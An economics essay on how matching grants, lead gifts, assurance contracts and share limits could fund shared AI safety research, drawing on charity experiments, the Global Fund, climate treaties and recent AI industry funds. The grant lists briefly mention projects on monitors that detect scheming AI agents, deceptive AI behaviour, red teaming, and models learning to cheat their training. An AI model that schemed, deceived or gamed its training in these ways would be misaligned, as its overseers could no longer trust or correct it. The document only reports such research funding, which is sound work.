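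Once the first company has paid, each of the other three can break its promise, keep its dollar and lose only 40 cents' worth of research. A company that expects this won't pay first. So the promises have to be binding before anyone gives, for example through a signed contract or money that a third party already holds.

In *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (2006), Boadway, Song and Tremblay worked out what happens when only some parties can make binding commitments. They had in mind countries, which often break promises of aid, and called the two in their model Rome and Greece. To illustrate their formulas, we can assume that each country has $100m and puts equal weight on the public good and its other spending.

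| Arrangement | Rome gives | Greece gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither makes a binding promise | $33m | $33m | $67m |
| Only Rome promises a match, of 50 cents per dollar | $25m | $50m | $75m |
| Rome promises $44m if Greece gives at least $56m | $44m | $56m | $100m |
| Each promises to match the other dollar for dollar | $50m | $50m | $100m |

In this example, the efficient total is $100m. When both countries can promise to match, each wants to raise its match rate as long as paying the other to give costs less than giving directly. They stop raising their rates at dollar for dollar, where the two cost the same.

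When only Rome can promise to match, the result is bad for Greece. Rome raises its match until it gives nothing else. Greece pays $17m more than before and gets only $8m more of the public good, while Rome pays less. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) calls this a transfer paradox and shows that a commitment device can avoid it. An AI company whose rival offers a match should therefore ask what the rival will give if nobody takes up the offer.

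Rome's fixed sum in the third row avoids the shortfall because it leaves Greece only two totals to choose from. If Greece gives a dollar less than $56m, both countries go back to giving $33m. This is close to an assurance contract in which one contributor sets the target. Boadway and colleagues add that this arrangement also works with more than two countries, if one of them makes its gift depend on the total the others give. But Rome takes all of the gain. Greece ends up exactly as well off as with no deal, so it may hold out for better terms.

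A match on one public good can also fail when donors give to a second one. Suppose one of two countries matches gifts to the first good, and both countries later contribute to the second. Boadway and colleagues found that the countries then adjust their later gifts enough to cancel the match's effect on both goods. An AI company could respond in the same way to a match on, say, research into deceptive models by cutting its planned spending on open safety tests.

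They conclude that what determines who can commit remains "a very large open question". Companies can commit more easily than countries, because a court can enforce a contract between companies.

### What donors did when giving became cheaper

Fundraisers have tested sponsor matches on a large scale, although mostly on households. In August 2005 an American civil liberties charity wrote to 50,083 previous donors. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, assigned a third of them to receive an ordinary letter and the rest to receive letters offering matches of different sizes.

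| Match offered | Share who gave | Donors' gifts per letter | Gifts per letter with the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| $1 per dollar | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| $2 per dollar | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| $3 per dollar | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

Overall, the match offers raised the amount donors themselves gave per letter by 19% and the number of donors by 22%. Match rates above one-to-one did no better than a one-to-one match, and results were similar whether the letter capped the match at $25,000 or $100,000.

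Whether this counts as a success depends on where the sponsor's money would otherwise have gone. With a one-to-one match, the sponsor paid 94 cents per letter and donors gave about 12 cents more, so each extra dollar cost the sponsor roughly $7.50. With a three-to-one match, each extra dollar cost more than $22. If the sponsor would have given the money anyway, the charity gains the 12 cents at no extra cost. But a sponsor that put up new money hoping to attract much more from others would be disappointed.

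The effect also varied by state. The match raised the amount given per letter by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush, but did almost nothing elsewhere. Most of the charity's supporters were on the left, and Karlan and List suggest that the local political climate changed how people responded.

A match offer also shows donors that somebody with money believes in the project, which could raise gifts even if the price didn't matter. *Matched Fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2010) separates this effect from the effect of price. In June 2006 the Bavarian State Opera asked its ticket buyers to support music workshops for disadvantaged children. Some letters mentioned no other donor, some said that an anonymous donor was giving €60,000, and others said that he would use up to €60,000 to match gifts.

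| Letter | Average gift | Average with the match |
|---|---|---|
| No other donor mentioned | €74 | €74 |
| A donor is giving €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| He adds 50 cents per euro | €101 | €151 |
| He adds €1 per euro | €92 | €185 |

Announcing the €60,000, which fundraisers call a lead gift, nearly doubled the average gift. Using the same money as a match reduced what people gave, much as in the example where A saves $5m. A one-to-one match halved what donors had to give for each euro the project received, but the average amount that reached the project rose by only 40%, so donors gave less themselves. Slightly more people responded to the letters with a match (4.2%, against 3.5% for the lead gift), but the difference could be due to chance. Huck and Rasul concluded that a charity free to choose should announce the gift without using it as a match. If the donor insists on a match, the charity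 still does better by accepting the money than by refusing it.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. The American charity compared a match with a letter that mentioned no sponsor, so its 19% increase combined the effect of announcing a sponsor with the effect of lowering the price of giving. In Munich, too, donors gave more under a match than when the letter mentioned no sponsor.

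Epperson and Reif (2017) reviewed the experiments in *Matching Schemes and Public Goods* and found that matching mostly raised the total for the public good without reducing what people gave themselves, though they warn that context makes it hard to generalise. Karlan, List and Shafir's *Small matches and charitable giving* (2011) found that small matches tended to encourage a charity's active donors but had no effect or a bad one on people who had stopped giving. Huck's *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* summarises an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, where matching raised total giving by 37% because poor donors are much more sensitive to the price of giving.

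A match may also increase giving now at the expense of later giving. Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, found that students in Zurich who had received a match went on to give less than the others, enough to make the overall effect negative.

An AI company's finance department will notice the difference between a one-to-one and a three-to-one match, so the match rate may matter more to AI companies than it did to American households. A lead gift, like the seed money in Florida, would probably matter less to them.

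Huck's summary also recommends matching only the part of a gift above some threshold, such as slightly more than the donor gave last time. For company A, the sponsor could match only what A spends above its existing $20m. This would make extra research cheaper for A without paying it for research it already does. But A would have a reason to understate its existing budget.

### Matches that wait for others

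A sponsor can also refuse to pay anything until the other donors have given their share. *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity* (Rondeau and List, 2008) tested this with 3,000 supporters of the environmental group Sierra Club in British Columbia. Each group of 750 supporters received a different version of a letter asking for help in expanding a school programme. Every version promised refunds if the group that received it missed its target.

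| What the letter said | Donors | Average gift | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme needs $5,000 | 30 | $46 | $1,375 |
| It needs $5,000, and a donor has committed $2,500 | 37 | $44 | $1,620 |
| It needs $5,000, and a donor will match the first $2,500 | 36 | $34 | $1,235 |
| It needs $2,500 (no other donor mentioned) | 34 | $28 | $945 |

The refund made the second and third offers financially identical. Under both, the programme went ahead if supporters gave $2,500, and they got their money back if they gave less. The committed gift still brought in 31% more than the match, though with so few donors this could be chance. None of the four groups reached its target. The clearest result was that people gave much less on average when the letter named a smaller target.

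In a laboratory version with 240 students, groups of six needed $45 for a project that paid each member $9. Without a sponsor, students gave $7.53 each on average, almost exactly an equal share of the target. They gave $6.84 when a sponsor committed $22.50, and $5.76 when it instead matched the first $22.50 they gave. The average group's total still rose, from about $45 to $64 with the committed gift and to $57 with the match, provided the group claimed the full match. The sponsor's $22.50 therefore added about $18 as a gift and $12 as a match.

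The students in the laboratory knew exactly what the project was worth to them, so they learned nothing about its quality from the sponsor's money. Rondeau and List think this is why a lead gift raised giving among Sierra Club supporters but not in the laboratory. If AI companies know equally well what alignment research is worth to them, a lead gift would probably replace part of what they would have given.

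A match can depend on how many donors take part rather than on how much they give. Anik, Norton and Ariely (2014), in *Contingent match incentives increase donations*, told people who gave through a charity website that the charity would match their gifts only if a set share (25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) of that day's donors switched to giving monthly. The 75% condition worked best, and *The Power of Matching Donations* (Ariely, 2014) puts the gain at up to 40%. A 75% requirement suggests that most people join in, and donors can still believe that the group will meet it.

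With four companies, a 75% condition would require three to take part, so one could still free-ride, as under the dominant assurance contract that needs three signatures. A 100% condition would bring back the holdout problem.

### Would the sponsor have paid anyway?

A match lowers the price of research for donors only if the sponsor's payment depends on what they give. Suppose a foundation has already decided to put $30m into an alignment fund, and announces that it will match companies' gifts up to $30m. The companies give $20m. The foundation matches that $20m and gives the fund the remaining $10m the following year. The announcement was accurate, but the companies' gifts did not change the total the foundation gave.

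A match can also raise so much that it reaches its cap, after which further gifts draw no matching money. If the companies give $35m, the foundation has reached its cap and would pay the same if one company gave $5m less. This happened in the opera campaign. Across all the letters, including some that tested other offers, donors gave more than €120,000 and used up the whole €60,000 match, so the last gifts drew nothing from the lead donor. The recipients don't seem to have expected this, since Huck and Rasul found that people gave different amounts at the two match rates.

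Karlan and List acknowledge that donors may see a match as "a marketing trick" and assume that the sponsor will pay regardless, or won't pay at all. They reply that the experiment still measures what a match does for a charity, whatever donors believe about it. That is enough for a fundraiser deciding which letter to send, but not for a company that gives because it thinks its dollar will bring in another.

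A sponsor can answer the objection with a contract that sends any unclaimed money to a cause that the companies don't benefit from, such as malaria treatment. The companies' decision would then determine whether the sponsor's money went to alignment research. But if they declined, the sponsor would have to give up research that it wants, and the companies might doubt that it would do so. If they accept, the sponsor's contribution to alignment research comes at the expense of malaria treatment.

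A sponsor that would pay anyway can say so and announce a lead gift, which in Munich raised more from donors than the match did. It can also use a match to let others choose where its money goes. If a foundation will spend $30m on alignment research in any case, a match lets the companies choose, through their gifts, which research groups receive the money.

### Matching in AI safety giving

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on large-scale risks, offers matching grants partly with the stated aim of deferring to some extent to other donors on how much a group should receive. The terms are in its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, where the S-Process is its method for combining the judgements of several advisers. The fund allocated $34.33m in 2025, about $29m of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

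The applicant chooses the match rate, a fundraising target and a deadline. The example rates range from 25 cents to $4 for each dollar raised. The fund matches whatever part of the target the applicant raises, as long as the match comes to at least $10,000 in a quarter. At 25 cents per dollar, an applicant would have to raise $40,000 in a quarter to receive anything. Gifts from both companies and individuals qualify, so an AI company could trigger a match by giving to an independent research group.

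The fund's formula favours applicants who ask for a match, especially at a low rate, because it counts the outside donations as part of what the fund's own money achieves. This is generous because a gift counts even if the donor promised it before the match, provided the money arrives afterwards, and even if the donor never heard of the match. Suppose an AI company promises a research group $1m in August, the fund announces a one-to-one match in September, and the company pays in October. The fund could owe the group up to $1m for a gift it did nothing to attract. Applicants can exclude regular donors from the match, but they don't have to.

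The pledges are also non-binding, although the fund describes them as a strong intention to pay. This may be good enough for a small charity, but rival companies that doubt each other would probably want a contract.

Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds software for studying competition between AI developers, has used one of these offers. The fund agreed to match gifts one to one up to $26,000, but the group had to raise at least $10,000 to receive any matching money. The full match would pay for seven months of work.

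Anthropic matches employees' donations of their company shares to charity one to one, on up to a quarter of each employee's equity grant. The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* and the jobs site Built In both describe these terms. Anthropic's job listings had earlier offered three to one on up to half of the grant. An employee with a $1m grant who gave the maximum that is matched would have sent $2m to charity under the older terms, including $1.5m from the company. Under the newer terms, the total is $500,000, including $250,000 from the company.

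This match is harder to dismiss as illusory, because the company's contribution depends on how much each employee gives. But employees choose the charity, and shared safety research is only one of the causes they could support. The match also doesn't depend on what OpenAI or Google DeepMind does, so it gives those companies no reason to pay.

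## What have AI companies paid into shared safety research so far?

Several AI companies have paid into two joint funds for safety research by outsiders, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Together the funds have raised about $48m, part of it from charities and governments. In 2026 one charitable foundation gave more than three times that total to a single research organisation.

### The AI Safety Fund

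Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded earlier that year. The other donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives the starting total as "over $10 million".

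The money was for researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups, mainly to develop evaluations and methods of red teaming, which means probing a model for dangerous behaviour as an attacker would. The Meridian Institute, another non-profit, ran the fund with advice from a committee that included experts from the AI companies.

The companies had a political reason to pay, because earlier in 2023 they had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models. The Forum described the new fund as an important part of keeping that promise.

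The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts the fund at $12m and describes two rounds of grants.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| When | Began in April 2024 | Awarded in November 2025 |
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4m | Just over $5.2m |
| Average grant | About $330,000 | About $470,000 |

The first round of grants paid for tests of biological risks, ways of dealing with dangerous capabilities, and research on detecting deceptive behaviour by AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names the second-round recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals.

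| Recipient | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that look for scheming by AI agents |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and what attackers can do |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of AI agents |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents |
| California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect biological threats |
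| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biological risks |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Morgan State University | How people do cybersecurity work with and without AI |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark, and a study of how much AI helps people |

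Most of these projects measure what a model could do if misused. Apollo Research's project is the clearest example of alignment research, because it concerns models that pursue goals their users don't know about. A company that wanted more alignment research would therefore have got little of it from this round.

Some of the results are also not fully public. SecureBio used a grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model solves practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics who work on biological risks can get the questions. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and is holding them back until reviewers decide whether publishing them would help attackers.

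A company that paid nothing can use the virology test as easily as one that paid. Someone already controls access to material like this, though, so a fund could limit it to companies that contributed. Tabarrok's model suggests this would end free riding, but the models of companies outside the fund would go untested.

The fund requested proposals for its second round in late 2024 and announced the winners in December 2025. In between, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The fund has taken about two years to award roughly $9m, so collecting pledges faster would not have brought researchers their money much sooner.

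The amount left in the fund is unclear. Subtracting the two rounds from $12m leaves at most $2.8m, before any running costs. But in the letter that opens the annual report, the Forum's director says the fund has allocated more than $10m, which would leave less than $2m. The Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". The Frontier Model Forum's progress page for the fund, *AI Safety Fund*, lists no new contributions and no news after December 2025.

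The Forum hasn't published what each donor gave. The amounts can't be worked out from its accounts either, because its income was only $2m in the 2024 financial year and $3m in 2025, too little to include the whole $12m fund. Four philanthropic donors paid part of the fund, so the four companies gave less than $3m each on average.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15m. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers, along with British and Canadian public bodies and several philanthropic funders. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and three other organisations joined, raising the total to £27m.

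OpenAI gave £5.6m ($7.5m), almost half of the new money and about a fifth of the whole £27m fund (about $36m). When the UK AI Security Institute announced the new total, it did not say how much the other partners gave. It also did not separate cash from computing time, which a cloud company could easily have given instead.

The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and funded 60 of them, or about one in 13 applications. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system that separates facts from opinions and has as few goals of its own as possible. Another went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply incentive theory to controlling AI. The Institute planned to open a second round of applications in summer 2026.

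According to Business Today, projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1m, and some also get computing resources and advice. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, administers OpenAI's grant. OpenAI said its money increases the number of approved projects the fund can support, without creating a separate programme or influencing which projects the Institute selects.

These terms protect the researchers' independence. They also make the Alignment Project a clear example of a fund that can grow one grant at a time. If the 60 grants used the whole £27m, they averaged £450,000, and OpenAI's money paid for about 12 of them. The rest could still have gone ahead without OpenAI. No company's payment was pivotal, and a target of £27m would have been arbitrary.

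At least four real companies contributed, although a fund like this raises nothing in the four-company example. They may value the research more than the example assumes, or they may gain something that doesn't depend on the research, such as goodwill from the British government or contact with researchers they could hire. OpenAI's public explanation was that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". The payments may also have been so small that the managers who weigh costs against returns never considered them.

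### Who has paid, and who hasn't

| Company | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founding donor | Backer since July 2025 |
| OpenAI | Founding donor | £5.6m in February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Founding donor | Backer since February 2026 |
| Google | Founding donor | Not among the named backers |
| Amazon | Not among the named donors | Backer since July 2025 |
| Meta | Not among the named donors | Not among the named backers |

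The companies have paid at least $7.5m into the two funds, since OpenAI's grant alone was that large. Their total is well under $48m, because that figure also includes everything charities and governments gave.

Amazon and Meta have seats on the Frontier Model Forum's board, but the Forum names only its four founding members as company donors to the AI Safety Fund. Meta's absence from both funds' donor lists is weak evidence of free riding. Meta can use the findings of both funds, but a company can also contribute to shared safety research in other ways, such as publishing its own work or making grants without a partner.

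Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases models anyone can download and modify, took this second route. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026), it offered up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, its service for customising models. It suggested work on safeguards that still work after someone modifies a model, on filters that remove hazardous material from training data, and on predicting when a model will learn to cheat its training. Even the largest award is below the low end of the typical range for Alignment Project grants, about $67,000.

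The credits can also cost Thinking Machines less than their face value, because it supplies them from its own computers. The research helps the company directly, as it had just released two open models. Other developers of open models would benefit without paying, but Thinking Machines has enough to gain that it still has a reason to fund the work.

### One foundation's $160m

Resolution, a research organisation formerly called Sequent, received $160m in 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. That is 21 times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is a base grant, and the other $52m depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs. Part of the base grant will go to other alignment researchers and to tools they share.

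The $52m condition protects Coefficient Giving from paying for staff or computers that Resolution can't use. It depends on the recipient, not on other donors as a match or provision point would. Resolution has no other funder for now.

Resolution plans to use AI to speed up mathematical work on alignment and to test the results in experiments. It argues that this needs a "critical mass" of leading researchers working closely together, with plenty of computing power. If that's right, a tenth of the money would produce much less than a tenth of the progress, and Resolution is more like the $100m programme in the four-company example than the Alignment Project is. It is still not quite all-or-nothing, because Coefficient Giving found it worthwhile to commit $108m without the remaining $52m, and Resolution intends to grow further.

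Coefficient Giving could pay for this alone, so it didn't need an assurance contract. It was in the same position as company A would be if A valued the programme at $120m. AI companies will benefit from whatever Resolution publishes without having paid for it. The grant came together six weeks after the first conversation, and four rival companies would struggle to negotiate a joint contract that quickly.

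Later rounds may be harder to fund in this way. Once it has shown results, Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources, including the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI, and people who will become rich when Anthropic goes public. Their donations would come from the value of AI companies, but the companies themselves wouldn't be paying.

These sums are tiny beside what the industry spends on building AI. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the leading technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure such as data centres. Even $100bn would be about 2,000 times as much as the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project have raised together. This compares infrastructure spending with research funding and leaves out companies' internal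 safety research, but it does show that the companies could afford a $100m programme.

### A standards body with no published budget

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that it should have substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, so that it could hire good engineers and pay for large-scale testing. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

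The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. They first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

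The companies then went ahead without the government on a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they aim to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They don't appear to have launched it by early December.

According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, the body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and approve auditors. These tasks mostly apply safety methods rather than discover them. Some of the work could still count as shared safety research, for example if the body developed a better test and published it.

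The cost depends on whether the body runs tests itself, which the working group has not settled. Approving auditors would be cheap, but testing the most capable models takes a lot of computing. A government centre already does some of this testing, and some members of the group think it has too few resources. None of the reports includes a budget or a formula for dividing the cost.

The companies modeled the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. Most brokers that deal with the public have to join FINRA and pay its fees, so they can't free ride. No law would require an AI company to join the new body, and its founders have not announced what powers it would have over members. Meta and many developers of open models will probably stay outside its first round of evaluations.

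If only the three founders pay, everyone else can use the standards for free, but if the body charges every developer, it will look more like a cartel. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His objection is about who writes the rules, so charging developers without giving them a vote would strengthen it.

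### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, hire independent auditors, and set up board committees to review the auditors' findings.

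Each company would pay for its own controls and auditor. That could increase what companies spend on safety, but it doesn't commit any of them to funding research that others can use. The commitments are also voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing them. The Associated Press notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

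Still, the accord brought in Meta, which is not part of either research fund. Signing a joint statement with rivals is much easier than agreeing on how to share costs, so Meta's signature is weak evidence that it would pay.

The Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group commissioned a study of AI risks in cybersecurity, biology and loss of control over models, and asked the official Emil Michael to set up a way of reporting incidents. A single study is much smaller than a research programme, and it isn't evidence of what companies would contribute to one.

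### Did any payment depend on what others paid?

Neither fund's published terms make one company's payment depend on another's. The Frontier Model Forum's announcement of the AI Safety Fund names eight donors and gives a total, but mentions no target, refund or match. OpenAI's published terms for the Alignment Project cover only who administers the money and who selects the projects.

The companies may have privately set conditions on their contributions. The founders of the AI Safety Fund all announced their commitments on the same day, which is consistent with each having agreed to pay only if the other three did. But an industry body would normally name its members in one press release, whatever they had agreed.

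The Alignment Project's donors joined in two groups, seven months apart. When OpenAI gave its £5.6m, it knew that Anthropic, Amazon and public bodies in Britain and Canada had already joined. That would have reassured OpenAI if it feared paying alone, but the £15m from others would also have been a good reason to stay out if it wanted to free ride. The chance to free ride didn't keep OpenAI out, but that doesn't mean it paid because Anthropic had.

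The companies also had little reason to ask for conditions on such small sums. A company that put less than $3m into the AI Safety Fund risked a trivial amount, and the fund could still make useful grants if a rival dropped out. Companies would worry much more about wasting money at the scale of Resolution's grant, but they do not appear to have attempted a joint research programme of that size. Neither the companies nor the Forum has published the agreements behind the 2023 fund, which would show whether its founders asked each other for any guarantee.

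## What happens when a few large funders make their money depend on each other's?

Governments and foundations have publicly agreed to make their funding depend on each other's. These agreements are a closer comparison for AI companies than crowdfunding is, because a few funders supply most of the money, each knows who the others are, and each can check whether the others have paid.

### A limit on the American share

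The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, set up in 2002, pools money from governments, foundations and companies to make grants to health programmes in poorer countries. It asks donors for new pledges every three years. The United States is the largest donor, and for two decades US law limited its contributions to 33% of the total. *The enduring impact of the 1:2 match requirement*, a defence of the rule by the advocacy group Friends of the Global Fight, describes the limit as $1 for every $2 that others give.

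Suppose other donors give $9bn and the US is willing to give $5bn, but the limit allows it to give only about $4.5bn. If France adds $100m, the US can add $50m. If France cuts $100m, the US has to cut $50m, and the Global Fund loses $150m. The limit therefore works like a match of 50 cents per dollar, and it spares American taxpayers from covering for donors who don't pay. If the US wanted to give only $3bn, it would be under the limit, and France's decision wouldn't change the American contribution.

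The US reached the limit in 2004, the first year it applied. *US Unlikely to Contribute is Full Global Fund Pledge* (Rivers, 2004) reports that Congress had approved $547m, but by the end of July other donors had paid only enough to justify about $426m. Randall Tobias, who ran the American AIDS programme, could have moved the other $120m into that programme. Instead, he gave the other donors two more months to pay. *The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis, and Malaria* (Copson and Salaam, 2005) reports that the US held back $87.8m that year and carried it over to 2005, so the extension released roughly $33m.

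Even that $33m may not have drawn in any new money. When Tobias extended the deadline, other donors had promised but not yet paid $190m, and most had set their 2004 contributions before Congress adopted the rule. Tobias also announced that from 2005 he would count contributions cumulatively, so a late payment would still unlock American money the following year.

The limit has since held back larger amounts of US money. This table compares what the US offered in three rounds with what the other donors' pledges allowed it to pay.

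| Round | Most the US offered | Pledged by others | Allowed US payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | $5bn | about $8bn | about $4bn |
| 2023–2025 | $6bn | just over $9.8bn | about $4.9bn |
| 2026–2028 | $4.6bn | about $8.1bn | about $4.0bn |

The first round's figures come from the Global Fund (2013), the second's from Friends of the Global Fight (2026), and the third's from KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a health policy group's running summary. The legal limit lapsed in March 2025, but Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States* reports that the US attached the same condition to its latest pledge. Unused room from earlier rounds might let the US pay a little more than the table shows, but other donors still gave too little to release roughly $2.7bn of American money over the three rounds.

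Congress did act on the limit. The American instalment was smaller in 2024, and KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026) quotes the official explanation that this was "a result of other donor contributions". For 2025, President Biden requested $1.2bn, over $800m less than the US gave in 2023. KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2025 President’s Budget Request* (2024) attributes the cut to the limit.

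### Did the other donors give more?

In 2013 Britain and the Gates Foundation also set conditions. Britain offered £1bn ($1.6bn), but no more than 10% of the round's total, and the foundation offered up to $200m to match other donors. If the American and British governments both gave the maximum share their conditions allowed, they would supply about 43% of all the money, so an extra dollar from Germany would bring in another 76 cents from them.

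Much of this money still went unclaimed because other donors gave too little. Britain would have paid its full £1bn only if the round had raised $16bn, but it raised $12bn. *ONE Applauds Global Commitments to Fight HIV/AIDS, TB and Malaria* (2013), a statement by the anti-poverty group ONE Campaign, says that more than $1bn was "left on the table".

Friends of the Global Fight credits the American limit with making others give more. As evidence, it notes that after the US raised its pledge by 28% in 2022, Canada, the European Commission, Germany and Japan made similar increases. But the same limit had applied in the previous round, so the limit alone can't explain the rise. Those donors may have followed the American example, or they may have planned to give more anyway.

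In the next round most of the large donors cut back. The US lowered its offer to $4.6bn. Britain pledged 24% less than it had paid on average over three rounds, and Canada 9% less, according to Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment*. France cut its contribution by 58% and told Health Policy Watch that it had to reduce its budget deficit (*Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*). A 50-cent match was too weak to outweigh that budget pressure.

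The limit could even have held donations down. Copson and Salaam describe a worry in 2005 that other donors would treat two-thirds of the total as their fair share and give no more. The administration had requested $300m for 2006, so the others might have felt obliged to give just $600m, for a total of $900m, while the Global Fund estimated that it needed $3.6bn.

A different failure was that the US itself fell behind on its payments. Other donors' pledges for 2023–2025 had unlocked about $4.9bn in US money, which Congress had approved. By November 2025 the US had paid $3.12bn, and KFF's August 2026 update reports that the administration still hadn't paid everything it owed. Friends of the Global Fight calls the rule a way to hold other countries to their pledges, but those countries had no similar way to make the US pay. An AI company that paid first, relying on a rival's promised match,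 would be in the same position as those countries.

A share limit also works differently when several funders adopt one. Suppose the four companies agree to pay $36m, $29m, $21m and $14m towards the $100m programme, and each refuses to pay more than its planned percentage of the total. If D drops out, the other three can supply at most 86% of any total, so each has to cut its payment, which lowers the total and forces further cuts until all three pay nothing. Four such limits work like a unanimity rule and create the same holdout problem. The Global Fund avoids this because most of its donors pay regardless of what the others give. Companies could leave some slack by setting their limits above their planned shares, for example at 45% for A instead of 36%.

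### Treaties that wait for enough members

Governments also use thresholds to decide when a treaty takes effect. The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in December 2015, was to enter into force 30 days after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had formally joined. Neither a few large emitters nor many small ones could therefore bring it into force on their own. China and the United States, which together produced about 38% of emissions, joined on the same day in September 2016. The European Union joined a month later, taking the total past 55%, and the agreement took effect on November 4.

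Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, also required 55 countries and 55% of emissions, but counted only the carbon dioxide that industrialised countries had emitted in 1990. The US accounted for about 36% of that and Russia for about 17%, so when the US refused to join in 2001, the remaining countries couldn't reach 55% without Russia. This let Russia hold out, and it appears to have got something in return. It ratified in late 2004, months after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in 2005.

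The Kyoto Protocol took seven years to come into force and the Paris Agreement took one, although their thresholds were nearly the same, so the threshold can't account for the difference. One explanation is that joining the Paris Agreement committed countries to much less. Each country sets its own emissions target and must submit and update it, but has no legal duty to meet it. The lack of a legal duty also allowed President Obama to join without a Senate vote. Under the agreement, the committee that oversees compliance works in a "non-punitive" way.

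Once the agreement was in force, the threshold had no further effect. The US left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement remained in force each time. Under the general law of treaties, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership falls below the number required for it to take effect. In 2011, when its emissions were far above its Kyoto Protocol target, Canada announced that it would leave the protocol.

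A pledge among AI companies could borrow the double threshold, for example by requiring at least three signatories that together own 55% of the industry's computing power. But governments spend little when they sign a treaty and much more later, when the threshold no longer applies, whereas the Global Fund limit applies to every payment. For a five-year research programme, the companies would need either to deposit all the money at the start or to check the threshold again before each instalment.

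### Challenge grants for polio

In a challenge grant, a foundation gives or promises money on the condition that others raise a set amount. The Gates Foundation (2007) gave $100m for polio vaccination to Rotary, an international network of volunteer service clubs, which promised to raise the same amount over three years. Rotary planned to spend the foundation's $100m within one year, so most of it would be spent before anyone knew whether Rotary had raised its share. If Rotary fell short, the foundation's main sanction was to refuse further grants.

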